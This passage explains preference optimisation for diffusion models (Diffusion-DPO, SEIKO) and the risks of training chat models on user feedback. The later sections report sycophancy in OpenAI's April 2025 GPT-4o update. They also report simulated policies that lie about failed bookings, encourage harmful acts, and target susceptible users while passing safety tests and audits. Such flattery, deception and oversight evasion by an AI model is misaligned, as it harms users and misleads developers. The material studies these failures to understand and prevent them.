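Many different sequences of steps could lead to the same image, so computing the image's exact probability, which DPO requires, is impractical. Diffusion-DPO instead uses an upper bound on the loss that it can compute one step at a time, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. It adds noise to both images in a stored pair, then compares how well the policy and the reference model predict that noise. If E is the squared error of a prediction, the loss has the form

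−log σ(k × g), where g = [E_ref(winner) − E(winner)] − [E_ref(loser) − E(loser)]

The number k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for each step. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.30 on both images, and the policy's is 0.27 on the winner and 0.32 on the loser. Then g is 0.05, and with k at 20 the loss is 0.31. Policy errors of 0.32 on the winner and 0.37 on the loser give the same loss, even though the policy has become worse at predicting the noise in both images. DPO has the same weakness in text models.

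Diffusion-DPO can train on datasets such as Pick-a-Pic without generating any images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents it as a way to avoid the cost and instability of RLHF. A related method, D3PO, falls between Diffusion-DPO and RLHF. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), its objective is similar to Diffusion-DPO's, but it uses the partly noisy images from the model's own generation process instead of adding noise to finished images.

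Offline training avoids paying labellers to judge unusable images, but the trained model may still produce them. The model also can't learn about kinds of images missing from the collection. In chemistry and biology, a large collection of relevant labels may not exist, because each label can require a laboratory experiment.

### Exploring close to the pre-trained model

*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this problem, though its labels are numerical scores instead of preferences. Nearly all possible arrangements of atoms or pixels are invalid, so a method that simply favours unfamiliar outputs will waste most of its labels on invalid ones.

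Their method, SEIKO, assumes that the pre-trained model generates only valid outputs. It repeats four steps:

1. The current model generates a batch of outputs.
2. An experiment or a judge scores them, and the developer adds the scores to all the earlier ones.
3. The developer fits a reward model r̂ and a measure of its uncertainty u to the scores.
4. Training updates the generator to maximize r̂ + u, minus penalties for moving away from the pre-trained model and from the previous version. This step needs no new scores.

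Let α be the strength of the penalty toward the pre-trained model and β the strength of the penalty toward the previous version. The ideal updated model then generates each output with a probability proportional to

exp((r̂ + u)/(α + β)) × p_previous^(β/(α+β)) × p_pretrained^(α/(α+β))

An output with zero probability under the pre-trained model keeps zero probability, however high its score. The method can therefore explore optimistically among valid outputs while staying conservative about all others.

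Uehara and colleagues use a schedule in their proof in which β grows from round to round. Combining the formulas for successive rounds then shows that the new model is the pre-trained one, reweighted by the average of all the optimistic scores so far. One round of bad scores therefore has limited influence.

A real generator will occasionally produce invalid outputs, so the protection depends on the strength of the penalties. Suppose 90% of the pre-trained model's outputs are familiar and have an optimistic score of 0.55, while 10% are unusual but valid and have a score of 0.8. One output in 100,000 is invalid, and the reward model wrongly gives it 0.9. With α + β at 0.1, one update raises the share of unusual valid outputs to more than half, and invalid ones remain below 0.02%. With α + β at 0.01, the same update would make 69% of outputs invalid. However, stronger penalties also hold back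 valid outputs that the pre-trained model rarely produces.

### How well guided exploration worked

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on generating fluorescent proteins, drug-like molecules and attractive images from Stable Diffusion. They limited it to 2,000 scores for proteins, 10,000 for molecules and about 15,000 for images, collected in four rounds. One version of SEIKO measures uncertainty from the features of earlier outputs, much as DEPO does for pairs. The other, called bootstrap, measures it using several reward models fitted to different samples of the data.

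| Method | Proteins | Molecules | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch from the pre-trained model | 3.66 | 0.82 | 7.22 |
| Online PPO | 3.63 | 0.76 | 6.13 |
| SEIKO without the bonus or β penalty | 3.62 | 0.72 | 6.24 |
| SEIKO, feature-based | 3.84 | 0.86 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 3.87 | 0.88 | 7.77 |

Both versions of SEIKO beat training on a single batch of scored outputs, but the two simpler online methods did worse than single-batch training on every task. Collecting data in rounds was therefore not enough by itself. One of the simpler methods is SEIKO without the bonus or the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much each of these two parts contributed.

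The results also depend on trained predictors, used in place of laboratory tests and human judges. A molecule with a high predicted score might fail in practice, and a model can exploit the mistakes of an aesthetic predictor, as with any reward model. Uehara and colleagues measured reward and diversity but not the share of invalid outputs, so their experiments are only indirect evidence for the protection against invalid outputs that the method should provide in theory.

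People can also score images during training. *HERO* (2024) describes a method that turns simple human feedback on Stable Diffusion's images into a continuous reward. The method starts generation from the noise that led to images people liked, which keeps new images close to those. It needed a quarter of the feedback its baseline did, but starting from past successes presumably makes the model less likely to find an entirely different kind of good image.

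### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When live users supply the labels, developers can't explore with one policy and release another, because users have to see a response before they can rate it. Users' ratings also tend to reflect how a response felt at the time rather than whether it served them well.

OpenAI encountered this problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update on April 25, 2025, and started withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

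The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose, in an invented example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.7. If user ratings make up 20% of the combined reward, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.54 to 0.46. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.52 to 0.48.

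Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing flaws in that signal.

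The case is evidence about a poor reward signal more than about online data. OpenAI doesn't report which versions of the model wrote the rated responses or how old the ratings were. Training on a stored collection of thumbs-up ratings could also have taught the model to flatter. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Live use also revealed the problem. After monitoring the release for two days, OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong.

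OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with personality and similar behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing and to consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. These measures delay updates and require developers to use their judgement to overrule favourable numbers.

### Learning to target susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had undergone safety training. In each round, the latest policy talked to users simulated by other language models, and the users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the policy with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from individual responses rated good or bad instead of from pairs.

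Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the policy encouraged drug use or violence when the user wanted approval for it. When a booking tool failed, the policy claimed the booking had succeeded, because the simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. The policy learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and behaved appropriately with everyone else. In a simplified case where susceptible users reward only harmful advice and others reward only good advice, always giving good advice satisfies 98% of users, so the policy has an incentive to identify the other 2% and give them harmful advice.

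Targeted harm is also hard to detect. If a policy behaves harmfully in 80% of its conversations with 2% of users, an audit of 100 random conversations will include no harmful ones about one time in five. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, the trained policy scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

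- **Safety data:** They mixed general safety data, including HH-RLHF, into every round. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The policy did score better on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.
- **Filtering:** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it considered harmful. This often helped, but in the booking task it replaced one form of deception with another. The policy stopped lying about successful bookings and instead subtly discouraged users from booking at all.

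They argue that imperfect feedback is the root cause, and they found similar results with another training method. Paid labellers can make the same mistakes, but a policy usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its response, so it can't adapt to that person. Anthropic's early procedure was a partial exception, because its labellers conversed with the model.

Online sampling probably still made the harm worse. In most tasks, the starting policy almost never behaved this way, so a fixed batch of its responses would have contained few harmful ones to reward. Repeated rounds let the policy build on each small step that users liked, without any exploration bonus. Williams and colleagues didn't run an offline comparison, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also simulated all the users, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic.

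### What later live tests found

Live products have since shown milder versions of the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a reward model to predict when users would give a response a "Love" reaction. They tested a baseline and two policies that gave this prediction different weights, each on at least a million live prompts. Love reactions increased with the weight, but the policy with the higher weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

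*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models improved over repeated rounds in production, suggests why. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "good night" are common, so a model trained to predict their ratings came to score flattery highly. Users also tended to rate the final answer instead of an earlier clarifying question, so the model learned to score long answers above clarifying questions.

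The developers concluded that such models were unsuitable for direct use in online reinforcement learning. They still used the models' scores, along with others, to rank sampled responses and choose the best for training. This safeguard resembles χPO's limit on probability ratios, because choosing the best of eight samples can't make any response more than eight times as likely in one round, however badly the score overrates it. The limit also applies to good responses, so the policy learns more slowly from useful signals.

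The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training a video recommender on real user signals with training it on a reward model. In one set of live tests, user signals raised watch time by 0.61% and the reward model by 0.54%. The report argues that real signals are harder to exploit because they reflect what users actually prefer. But the tests measured engagement, so the small advantage of user signals doesn't show that users were better off.

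Even an accurate live measurement can mislead if users change their behaviour. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve its average score by encouraging users to send prompts that it handles well. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, and its users send equal numbers of each, so its success rate is 60%. Model B succeeds on 78% and 38%, but its users learn to send easy prompts 80% of the time, so its success rate is 70%. Testing both models on the same fixed prompts would show that B is worse, but it would also miss real improvements that users need time to discover.

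Developers can also look beyond immediate reactions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single positive reaction. If a policy raises one measure by exploiting users, the developer can see this in the other measures and penalize the behaviour responsible. However, long-term measures take time to collect, so with weekly updates, a result that takes four weeks to observe describes a policy that is four versions old.
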